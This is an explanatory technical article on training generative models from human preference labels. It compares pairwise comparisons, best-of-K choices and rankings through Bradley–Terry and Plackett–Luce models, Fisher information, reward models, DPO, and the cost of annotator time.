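# Training generative models on human preferences with few labels: pairs, best choices, rankings and what they cost

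## How preference labels train a generative model

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, using people's judgements of its outputs. A person records which of two or more outputs for the same request is better, and training then makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. For language models, this step comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

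Developers turn to people because much of what users want can't be tested automatically. A program can run code or check a sum, but it can't settle whether an apology sounds sincere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats rewards from automatic checks as a complement to human preferences, since such checks usually cover only a narrow notion of quality. Judging is also easier than writing. Many people can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists this among the core intuitions for why the approach works. However, every judgement requires a person's attention.

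### One prompt, four outputs

Given the prompt "Write a short apology to my neighbour for last night's noise", the policy, which is the generative model being trained, samples four outputs. They differ because sampling involves chance. Output A apologises and offers to finish earlier next time. B only apologises. C is polite but so general that it could be about anything. D says that the neighbour is too sensitive. An annotator reads some or all of these outputs and records a judgement, which is one preference label.

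The label can take several forms. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees only A and B and picks A. In a best choice, the annotator sees all four outputs and picks A, which puts A above the others but leaves B, C and D unordered. In a ranking, the annotator sorts all four from best to worst (A, B, C, D). A top-m ranking falls between a best choice and a full ranking, because it orders only the best m of the K outputs shown. With K = 4 and m = 2, A comes first, B second, and C and D are unordered below them.

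All of these labels are relative. The annotator has recorded only that A beats the alternatives on offer, and A may still be a mediocre apology. Some interfaces ask for more, such as a grade on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the grade to better-or-worse when they train a reward model on it. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he says that almost everyone trains on pairs, and he calls the pair "a convention, not a law". Image generators commonly show several pictures at once and let the user pick.

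### From utilities to probabilities

People do not answer consistently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was made, reports that its trained annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Training methods therefore treat a label as a noisy choice. They assume that each output has a utility, an unobserved number for how good it is to the annotator, and that the output with the higher utility is chosen more often, though not always.

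The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper, makes this exact for two outputs:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the annotator prefers A to B, $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the four apologies have utilities 2, 1, 0 and −1. Then A beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and A beats D with probability σ(3), about 0.95. Adding 10 to every utility would change neither probability, so we can learn only differences in utility from these labels, not absolute values.

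For more than two outputs the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of best choices, each made from the outputs that remain:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}+e^{u_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}+e^{u_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_C}}{e^{u_C}+e^{u_D}}$$

With the same utilities, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37. The annotator picks A from all four with probability 7.39/11.48, or 0.64, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.67, then C over D with probability 0.73. The probability of the full ranking is the product of these, 0.31. An annotator who sorted at random would produce this order one time in 24, or about 4%. The probability of choosing A as best is the first factor, 0.64, and the probability of ranking A and B as the top two, in that order, is the product of the first two factors,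 0.43. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Real annotators break these assumptions. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can even be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of utilities can reproduce. Plackett–Luce also fixes the odds between A and B regardless of what else is on the screen. If C were a near copy of A, it would probably take most of its votes from A, but the formula assumes it takes votes from every output in proportion to that output's share. People also sometimes misclick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for that by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which would lower the 0.95 for A against D to about 0.91.

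### Training through a reward model

Nobody observes the utilities, so RLHF estimates them with a second network, the reward model. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For pairwise comparisons its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

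Here x is the prompt, $y_w$ is the output the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output y, φ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled pairs. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice, with scores in place of utilities. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the weights.

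Next comes the reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in the classic systems, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its weights θ, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. A reward model that has only seen ordinary apologies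 may give absurdly high scores to strange ones, and an optimiser will find them.

This stage needs no further human answers, which is much of its appeal on a tight budget. The InstructGPT team ran it for 256,000 episodes, each with one output and one score, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how a team can repeat the whole process. The team collects comparisons, fits the reward model and optimises the policy, then collects more comparisons that include the new policy's outputs.

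### Training the policy directly

There are other ways to use the labels. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, sort them into four families, one of which simply fine-tunes the policy to imitate the preferred outputs. The most important alternative to RLHF for what follows is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective. For any reward function r, the best possible policy under the KL penalty has a known form:

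$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

That is, take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless for text. But solving the equation for the reward gives a sum of two parts. One is β times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for the output and the reference's. The other is the troublesome term, β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

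$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ stands for $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where the numerator and denominator are the probabilities of output y under the policy and the reference. The rest is as before, with s replacing the reward. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every s is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the label is A over B. To raise the implied probability of that label to 0.73, training must raise the difference inside σ to 1. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, the odds of A against B must then grow about 22,000-fold. This takes only a small change per token (a word or piece of a word), because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.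 Multiplying the probability of each of a hundred tokens by 1.1 is roughly enough.

Each step of DPO raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, the model produced mostly meaningless text on summarisation, including one word repeated over and over. The same substitution works in the Plackett–Luce formula, so DPO also has a version for rankings. Diffusion-based image generators do not supply these output probabilities directly, so DPO needs an approximation for them.

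DPO is simpler to run, but it is not clearly the better choice when labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues interpret recent theory as favouring an explicit reward model when sample efficiency is the main concern, and DPO when the policy can represent the underlying preferences well.

### How many labels the early systems used

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, annotators compared pairs of video clips rather than text. The clips lasted one to two seconds and showed simulated robots or Atari games. The robot tasks took 700 human comparisons each and the games 5,500. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The team also ran the tasks with a simulated annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task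 where the humans did better. Results varied more on the games. With human labels, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, and asked annotators to choose the best of four continuations. For style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, they trained the model on 5,000 of these choices, and human evaluators preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. Using 20,000 labels barely helped, as evaluators preferred the resulting model to the 5,000-label one only 52 or 53% of the time. For summarisation, they used 60,000 labels, and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, more labels of the same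 kind would also have taught the model to copy.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between 4 and 9 outputs per prompt, and the reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. They split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before they dropped ties. The dataset therefore has about 33,000 labels if one counts rankings and several hundred thousand if one counts pairs, and neither figure is easy to compare with Christiano's 700.

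### What a limited budget leaves to decide

Someone with a budget for a thousand human answers must decide whether to ask for pairwise comparisons, best choices or rankings. A longer question yields more information per answer but takes the annotator more time. The form of the answer then constrains the training loss. A ranking can be used whole in the Plackett–Luce loss or split into pairs for the pairwise loss, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence.

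By default, annotators label random samples from the policy. Active selection instead uses a computed criterion to choose which prompts or outputs to label, to avoid wasting questions on comparisons that everyone would answer the same way. Because the policy changes as it trains, labels collected at the start may describe outputs it no longer produces. On-policy labels are collected on samples from the current version, so annotators must be available during training.

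A judge model, an AI model that supplies preference labels in place of a person, can answer some of the questions. It can label far more of them than people can, but it has its own biases. Lambert says the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not publicly known. The buyer still has to decide how many human labels to buy. Annotation companies may need a schedule weeks ahead, so the buyer often has to commit to a number before seeing how the first batch affected the model.

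## How much a pair, a best choice and a ranking reveal

The simplest way to compare the three kinds of label is to count the possible answers. A pairwise comparison has two, so it carries at most one bit. A best choice among K outputs has K possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ K bits. A ranking has K! (1 × 2 × … × K), so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits. For four outputs, the limit is 2 bits for a best choice and 4.6 for a ranking. For nine, it is 3.2 and 18.5. On this count, a best choice from 64 images would carry as much information as six comparisons.

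It is worth less than two, because the count measures how unpredictable the answer is, and much of that unpredictability comes from the annotator's own inconsistency. If two apologies are equally good, the annotator picks each one half the time under the Bradley–Terry model, so the answer has an entropy (its unpredictability in bits) of one bit, the most that a two-way answer can have. Yet even someone who knew both utilities exactly could not predict the answer.

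The information in a label is its entropy minus the entropy that comes from noise. Suppose we know that one of two apologies is better by one unit of utility, but not which one. Before we ask a labeler, either answer is equally likely, so the label's entropy is one bit. Even if we knew which apology was better, we would expect it to win only 73% of the time, and a 73–27 choice has an entropy of 0.84 bits. The label therefore gives us 0.16 bits about which apology is better, compared with one bit from a noiseless label.

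### Fisher information

That calculation depends on what we believed beforehand. Statisticians usually prefer a measure that does not, called Fisher information. It captures how sharply the probability of an answer changes when the unknown quantity changes. For an unknown number d and an answer y with probability p(y | d), it is

$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\log p(y \mid d)\right)^2\right]$$

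where the average runs over the possible answers. Information from independent labels adds up. Its total also limits how precise an estimate can be, because no unbiased estimate of d can have a variance below 1 divided by the total. This limit is the Cramér–Rao bound.

For a pairwise comparison with utility difference d, the formula reduces to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), the probability that A wins times the probability that B wins. This is 0.25 when the outputs are equally good. A hundred such comparisons give 25 units of information, so the standard error of the estimated difference is at least 0.2.

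The expression is highest, at 0.25, when the two outputs are equally good and each answer is pure noise. One answer about such a pair tells us nothing by itself, but a hundred answers that split about evenly show that the difference is small. When d is 3, the better output wins 95% of the time and each label contributes only 0.045. The better output would also win almost every time if d were 4, so a label does little to distinguish the two values.

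With more than two outputs there are several unknowns, and the information becomes a matrix. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, worked it out for the Plackett–Luce model. If p is the list of probabilities with which the annotator picks each output on offer, one best choice contributes

$$\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

The first term has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second holds the products of every two of them. Adding up the diagonal of the result gives the total information over all the directions in which the utilities can differ, which is 1 − Σpᵢ². If the K outputs are equally good, each pᵢ is 1/K and the total is (K − 1)/K. For a pair it is 1/2. Dividing one by the other gives the worth of a best choice, measured in pairwise comparisons:

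$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}$$

This never reaches 2, however many outputs the annotator looks at.

A full ranking is a series of such choices, so its information is the sum of theirs, with r the number of outputs that remain at each choice:

$$\sum_{r=2}^{K} \frac{r-1}{r} = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$$

In pairwise comparisons that makes 2(K − H_K), which keeps growing with K. For a top-m ranking we stop the sum after m choices.

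| Outputs shown | Best choice | Top-2 ranking | Full ranking | Every pair asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 3.83 | 6 |
| K = 9 | 1.78 | 3.53 | 12.3 | 36 |

*Worth of the labels in pairwise comparisons, when all outputs are equally good.*

All these figures are per label and not per minute, and ranking nine outputs obviously takes longer than comparing two.

The matrix also shows that a best choice among K outputs puts 1/K of information on each of the K − 1 independent directions in which their utilities can differ, whereas a comparison puts its whole 1/2 on one direction. A larger set therefore spreads a nearly fixed amount of information over more directions. This has some use, because a single best choice can link four outputs, which would otherwise take at least three comparisons. Links matter because utilities are relative. Hajek and colleagues point out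 that if annotators never compare anything in one group with anything in another, no amount of labelling will place the two groups on a common scale.

### Why 36 pairs are worth 12

The InstructGPT team split each ranking of nine outputs into 36 pairs. According to the table, such a ranking reveals only about as much as 12 comparisons, a third of what the number of pairs suggests.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that, in a Plackett–Luce ranking, the probability of A landing above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, regardless of the other outputs. Each pair is therefore valid as a comparison on its own, but the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. If three outputs are equally good, A beats B half the time and C half the time. If those two results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. In a ranking, A beats both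 whenever it comes first, which is a third of the time. Knowing that A beat B makes it more likely that A also beat C, so the second result adds less information. On average, each of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine provides 0.34 times as much information as a separate comparison. In a ranking of four, the figure is 0.64.

The gap widens with K. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which ranks optimisation algorithms instead of texts, gives an example with twelve candidates. Eight rankings cover every pair eight times, which would otherwise take 528 separate comparisons. But by the formula above, those rankings are worth about 142 comparisons between equals, so anyone who treats them as 528 independent results will be far too confident.

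A fairer test of long rankings keeps the number of outputs that annotators look at constant. Hajek and colleagues did this in a simulation. They generated rankings of 1,024 items under Plackett–Luce and cut them into groups of equal size, from 512 items down to 2, so that every item appeared equally often whatever the group size. The squared error from pairs was about four times the error from long rankings when the utilities were equal, and about six times when they were spread between −2 and 2.

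The factor of four agrees with the formula. Per output shown, a pair yields half a comparison, a ranking of four yields 0.96, a ranking of nine yields 1.37, and the limit for very long rankings is 2. A ranking of nine therefore achieves more than half of the possible gain over pairs. Hajek and colleagues also proved a limit that applies beyond Plackett–Luce, to any model in which each output's utility gets its own independent noise. Even for an estimator given the annotator's momentary utility for each output, noise included, the error shrinks only in proportion to the number of outputs shown. The value of a ranking can thus grow at most like K, even though the number of pairs it contains grows like K².

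Someone who fine-tunes a model cares less about errors in the utilities than about how much worse the policy's chosen output is than the best one available. Until recently, theory about this shortfall was less developed than theory about utilities. The proven bounds did not improve when annotators ranked more outputs, and some got worse. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that does improve, for rewards that are a linear function of known features. With T rankings of K outputs each, their bound shrinks like 1/√(TK), so reaching a given bound with rankings of eight would take about a quarter as many labels as with pairs.

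The result requires an algorithm that picks outputs whose utilities it is still unsure about, because eight near-identical outputs would add little information. Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on two collections of questions with candidate answers, and the shortfall fell as K rose from 2 to 7. A reward model supplied the rankings, drawn from Plackett–Luce, so the experiment confirmed the mathematics but didn't test whether people can rank seven answers that reliably.

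### Searching for a near-best output

We may not need to estimate every utility. If the aim is to find one very good output among many candidates, asking people to pick the best of several seems natural, and we might hope that showing more candidates at once would speed up the search.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that it does not, or hardly. In their setting there are n candidates. In each round an algorithm picks K of them to show, using everything it has learned so far, and receives the winner. It must eventually name a candidate that would beat the true best one more than ½ − ε of the time, and it may fail with probability at most δ. They showed that any such algorithm needs on the order of

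$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

labels in the worst case, whatever K is. With 100 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 30,000. This gives the scale and not an exact number, because results of this kind leave out constant factors. The candidates in the hard cases are nearly equal, and telling near-equals apart is expensive.

Saha and Gopalan explain the result as two effects that cancel. A larger set tests more candidates at once, but a good candidate also has more rivals and wins less often. In the Fisher calculation, each output in a set of K near-equals wins about one label in K. Each label therefore carries about 1/K of evidence about any one output, and the total across all K outputs stays near 1.

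One of their algorithms, Trace-the-Best, shows the same pattern in the number of rounds it needs. It shows the current champion alongside K − 1 new candidates for (2K/ε²) ln(2n/δ) rounds. If a new candidate has clearly outperformed the champion, it becomes the new champion. The next batch then brings in another K − 1 candidates. A larger K means fewer batches, but each batch needs proportionally more rounds. Leaving out the shared factor, the number of rounds per new candidate is 2K/(K − 1), which is 4 for pairs, 2.67 for sets of four, and 2 in the limit. Pairs therefore need 2(K − 1)/K times as many rounds as sets of K, the same factor as in the table.

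Rankings do speed up the search. If the annotator orders the best m of the K outputs, the required number of labels falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan gave algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors. Their *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows the same pattern for the harder task of ranking all n candidates. Again, best choices bring no improvement in order of magnitude over pairs, and top-m rankings divide the number of labels by m.

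For small sets, the table is a better guide than the factor m. Going from a best choice to a full ranking multiplies the information by 2.6 when K = 4 and by 6.9 when K = 9. The theorem's factors would be 4 and 9, but the theorem gives only orders of magnitude, which are too coarse to separate 2.6 from 4 or 6.9 from 9.

### The assumption that lets sets be combined

These algorithms have to pool labels from many different sets, because a hundred candidates form 3.9 million sets of four, too many to estimate separate choice probabilities for each. Saha and Gopalan instead estimate pairwise probabilities, of which there are only 4,950. To compare A with B, they take all the labels from sets that contained both, keep those in which A or B won, and compute the fraction that A won.

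This works because Plackett–Luce keeps the odds between A and B fixed, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, traces the property to an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Because of this property, A's share of the labels that either A or B won converges to the probability that A would win a direct comparison. The convergence can be slow, since labels won by other outputs don't count. If annotators make 900 best choices from the same nine equally good outputs, any given pair will include the winner in only about 200 of them.

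Near copies, which generators often produce, break the independence assumption. Suppose A and B are equally good and a third output is almost identical to A. If A and its copy each get 25% of the votes and B gets 50%, A has one-third of the votes cast for A or B. The estimated utility of A is then 0.69 below B's, although the two are equal, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong number. A direct comparison of A and B would avoid the problem. A ranking would largely avoid it too, because an annotator who puts the two copies next to each other still places A above B half the time.

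### Ordering ten against picking from a hundred

A best choice can be a poor guide even when the annotator never makes a mistake, as *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) shows. The paper studies how to improve a point in a high-dimensional space without being able to compute a score for it. The point might be the random noise from which an image generator starts. The algorithm makes K randomly altered versions of the point, and the annotator ranks the best m. The algorithm then takes every pair the ranking implies, finds the vector from the worse version to the better one in each, and moves in the direction of the average of these vectors.

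Picking the best m of K versions and ranking them in order implies E = mK − (m² + m)/2 pairs. Ordering all of 10 versions therefore implies 45 pairs, and picking the best of 100 implies 99. Based on the number of pairs alone, picking the best of 100 should give a better direction than ordering 10.

But all 99 pairs contain the same winner. Averaging over them cancels out the random alterations of the losers and leaves those of the winner untouched. In a space with a hundred dimensions, most of what distinguishes the winner from the starting point is accidental and has nothing to do with why it won. Tang and colleagues captured this by also counting N, the number of ways in which two implied pairs share a version. Their bound on the variance of the estimated direction contains a term in 1/E, which shrinks as pairs accumulate, and a term in N/E², which reflects the overlap:

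$$\frac{N}{E^2} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{as } K \to \infty$$

When the annotator picks only the best version (m = 1), the overlap term stays near 1 however many versions they see. It is 0.99 for picking the best of 100, compared with 0.36 for ranking all of 10.

Tang and colleagues then tested both on two standard functions with 100 variables, where a program, not people, supplied perfectly accurate answers. Ranking all of 10 versions gave better results than picking the best of 100, and required inspecting only a tenth as many versions per step. They also used the method to improve images with their own rankings, but did not determine which K and m are best when the effort of ranking is counted.

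### What a best choice is good for

A best choice from 64 outputs provides only as much evidence about utilities as 1.97 comparisons. However, it also identifies a very good output, a benefit that Fisher information does not measure.

To see how good, imagine lining up everything the policy might produce for a prompt from worst to best, and give each output its quantile, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of what the policy produces. A random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of K samples falls below some level τ only if all K do, which has probability τᴷ. Its average quantile is therefore

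$$\frac{K}{K+1}$$

K/(K + 1) is 0.80 for four outputs, 0.90 for nine and 0.985 for 64. The chance that the pick is in the top tenth of the policy's outputs is 34%, 61% and 99.9%, respectively. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that K/(K + 1) is also an upper limit on how often such picks beat ordinary samples from the same policy.

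If we always returned the best of K samples, we would in effect be using a new policy, and we can ask how far it lies from the original one. Relative to the original, it makes an output at quantile u more likely by a factor of Kuᴷ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the new policy's outputs gives the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.64 for K = 4 and 3.17 for K = 64. Raising K from 4 to 64 increases the average quantile from 0.80 to 0.985 but multiplies the divergence by about five. Training methods penalize divergence from the reference policy, so the last few points of quality bring a large penalty.

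Researchers long used this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the K samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2K(K − 1)δ. Long answers from a language model easily meet this condition because any particular text is extremely improbable, but a policy with only a few possible answers does not. In their example, the policy has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At K = 64 the formula gives 3.17, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most eliminate the worse answer.

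The quantile and the KL formula also assume that no two outputs are equally good and that the annotator always finds the best one. The information table assumes the opposite extreme, in which all outputs are equally good and the annotator picks at random. Real labels fall between the two. For the four apologies from the first section, with utilities 2, 1, 0 and −1, an annotator who follows Plackett–Luce picks the best one 64% of the time. The average utility of the pick is 1.49, compared with 0.5 for a random apology and 2 for always picking the best. The winner of a comparison between two of the four, chosen at random, averages 1.10. Even with noise, the best choice gives about two-thirds of the possible improvement over a random apology, clearly more than a pair does.

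Which type of label is better to buy therefore depends on how it will be used. A reward model has to score outputs it wasn't trained on, so its training data should capture differences in utility across the whole scale, and rankings provide far more of this information. A team that only fine-tunes the policy to imitate preferred outputs mostly needs good examples, so the order of the remaining outputs is of little use.

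### When the outputs differ a lot

The table assumes equal utilities. This fits late training fairly well, when most samples are about equally good, but fits a mixed batch poorly. For the four apologies, the best choice is worth 1.04 comparisons between equals instead of 1.5, and the full ranking is worth 2.58 instead of 3.83. A comparison between two of the apologies, picked at random, is worth 0.56 instead of 1. Every label loses value when the outputs differ, but pairs lose the largest share, so the ranking is now worth about 4.6 such pairs instead of 3.8. In the simulation by Hajek and colleagues, the factor also rises, from four to six.

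The contrast is sharper when one output is much better than the rest. If A's utility is 5 and the other three are at 0, the annotator picks A 98% of the time, and the best choice is worth only 0.08 of a comparison. A full ranking is still worth about 2.4, but nearly all of that is information about how the three losers compare with each other, which may not be useful.

This loss concerns the size of the difference between outputs. Which output is better takes fewer comparisons to learn when the difference is larger. If one output is 3 units better than another, a single comparison orders them correctly 95% of the time. If it is 0.2 units better, reaching the same accuracy takes a majority vote over about 270 comparisons.

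Knowing the order of the outputs is sometimes not enough to choose the best policy. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the choice between a policy that always produces B and one that produces A or C with equal probability depends on whether B is closer in utility to A or to C. Perfectly consistent answers can't reveal this. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved a general version: the best policy can be impossible to identify from comparisons if annotators never err, or if they err in some unknown way. To infer distances in utility, we have to use how often people disagree with themselves or each other, and assume a specific relation between disagreement and distance, such as the logistic function.

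Near-certain preferences also make the utility estimates sensitive to small errors in the win rate. An output that wins 99% of its comparisons has an implied utility advantage of 4.6, which rises to 6.9 if it wins 99.9%. Telling those two win rates apart takes several hundred comparisons of the same pair, and an error in the estimate can carry over to other comparisons involving that output. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce have this sensitivity, but that Plackett–Luce is less affected. This modestly strengthens the case for rankings when some outputs are clearly better than others.

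### When no set of utilities fits

All of these numbers assume that utilities exist and that annotators choose according to them. If that is false, training still returns a set of utilities. For pairwise comparisons, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual training loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data.

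Suppose that preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 70% of the time. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. More labels would not improve the fit. If annotators see the pair of C and A less often than the others, the fitted utilities tilt towards ranking A first and C last. The result then depends on how often each pair is shown, as well as on what people prefer.

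Pukdee and colleagues also found a way to collect preference data that a Bradley–Terry model always describes exactly. This holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing outputs come independently from two separate sources. The utility of an output is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the winning source is to produce it than the losing source. A developer can collect such data by pairing outputs from a strong model with outputs from a weak one, but the data then reflect which source produced an output rather than any annotator's judgement.

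## What each kind of answer costs in time and error

The values in the last section are per answer, but buyers pay for annotators' time. If annotators err equally often in every format, ranking four outputs is worth more per hour than comparing pairs when it takes less than 3.83 times as long as one comparison. Picking the best of four is worth more when it takes less than 1.5 times as long.

Best–worst scaling asks the annotator for the best and worst of four outputs, which leaves only the middle two unordered. If the annotator in effect sorts all four as in the Plackett–Luce model and reports only the first and last, the answer is worth 3.58 comparisons. If the annotator picks the best and then makes a separate choice of the worst from the other three, it is worth 2.83.

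### Reading time and deciding time

A rough model of the annotator's work shows when each format is likely to be worthwhile. Suppose reading one output takes r seconds and deciding between two takes c seconds. Comparing two outputs takes 2r + c seconds. Ranking four takes about 4r + 4.67c seconds, because even the best sorting method needs an average of about 4.67 pairwise decisions. The table gives the two extremes, in multiples of the time for one comparison.

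| Answer about four outputs | Pays below | If reading takes all the time | If deciding takes all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Top-2 ranking | 2.83 | 2 | 4 |
| Best and worst | 2.83 to 3.58 | 2 | 4 |
| Full ranking | 3.83 | 2 | 4.67 |

In this model, a full ranking is worth the extra time unless a decision takes more than 4.4 times as long as reading an output, which seems unlikely for long texts. A best choice is never worth the extra time, because reading four outputs instead of two already doubles the time.

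The exception is when the annotator must also read something that all the outputs share, such as the article they summarise. If that takes p seconds, a best choice is worth the extra time when p is more than 2r + 3c. With two minutes for the article, 15 seconds per summary and 10 seconds per decision, a comparison takes 160 seconds and a best choice takes 210, only 1.3 times as long. People may also take in four pictures almost at a glance, and then the model doesn't apply. The model also includes only information about utilities, so it leaves out the other benefit of a best choice, finding a good output.

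### Comparisons and numerical scores

Most published timings compare pairwise comparisons with numerical scores, where the annotator grades one output at a time. Scores seem to carry more information, since two scores can be turned into a comparison but a comparison can't be turned into two scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigned each person to score or compare, and then converted the scores into comparisons.

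The converted scores did worse than direct comparisons on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted scores were wrong, against 17% of direct comparisons. So people apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The two tasks closest to preference labelling, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no right answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. The gaps there were smaller. For taglines, people disagreed on 31% of converted scores and 29% of direct comparisons, and for search results, on 27% and 22%.

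The comparison group also finished the tagline task sooner, in a median of 251 seconds against 342 for the scoring group. These times cover the whole task, though, and the comparison version paired the questions. If each question appeared in only one pair, the comparison group gave half as many answers, so each comparison of taglines took about 1.5 times as long as a score.

Later studies timed single answers, with mixed results:

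- Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, measured 10.7 seconds per comparison of two paintings and 27.3 seconds per score. Only five people's answers were usable, and all of them did the scoring first, so they had practice by the time they compared. For abstract paintings, their scores agreed with each other better than their comparisons did.
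- The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about 10 seconds for either kind of answer. Two people agreed on 90% of comparisons between captions of the same image and on 95% of comparisons between captions of different images. When the researchers converted scores into comparisons, agreement was 85%. The pairs from different images were easy, with an average gap of 2.6 points on a five-point scale.
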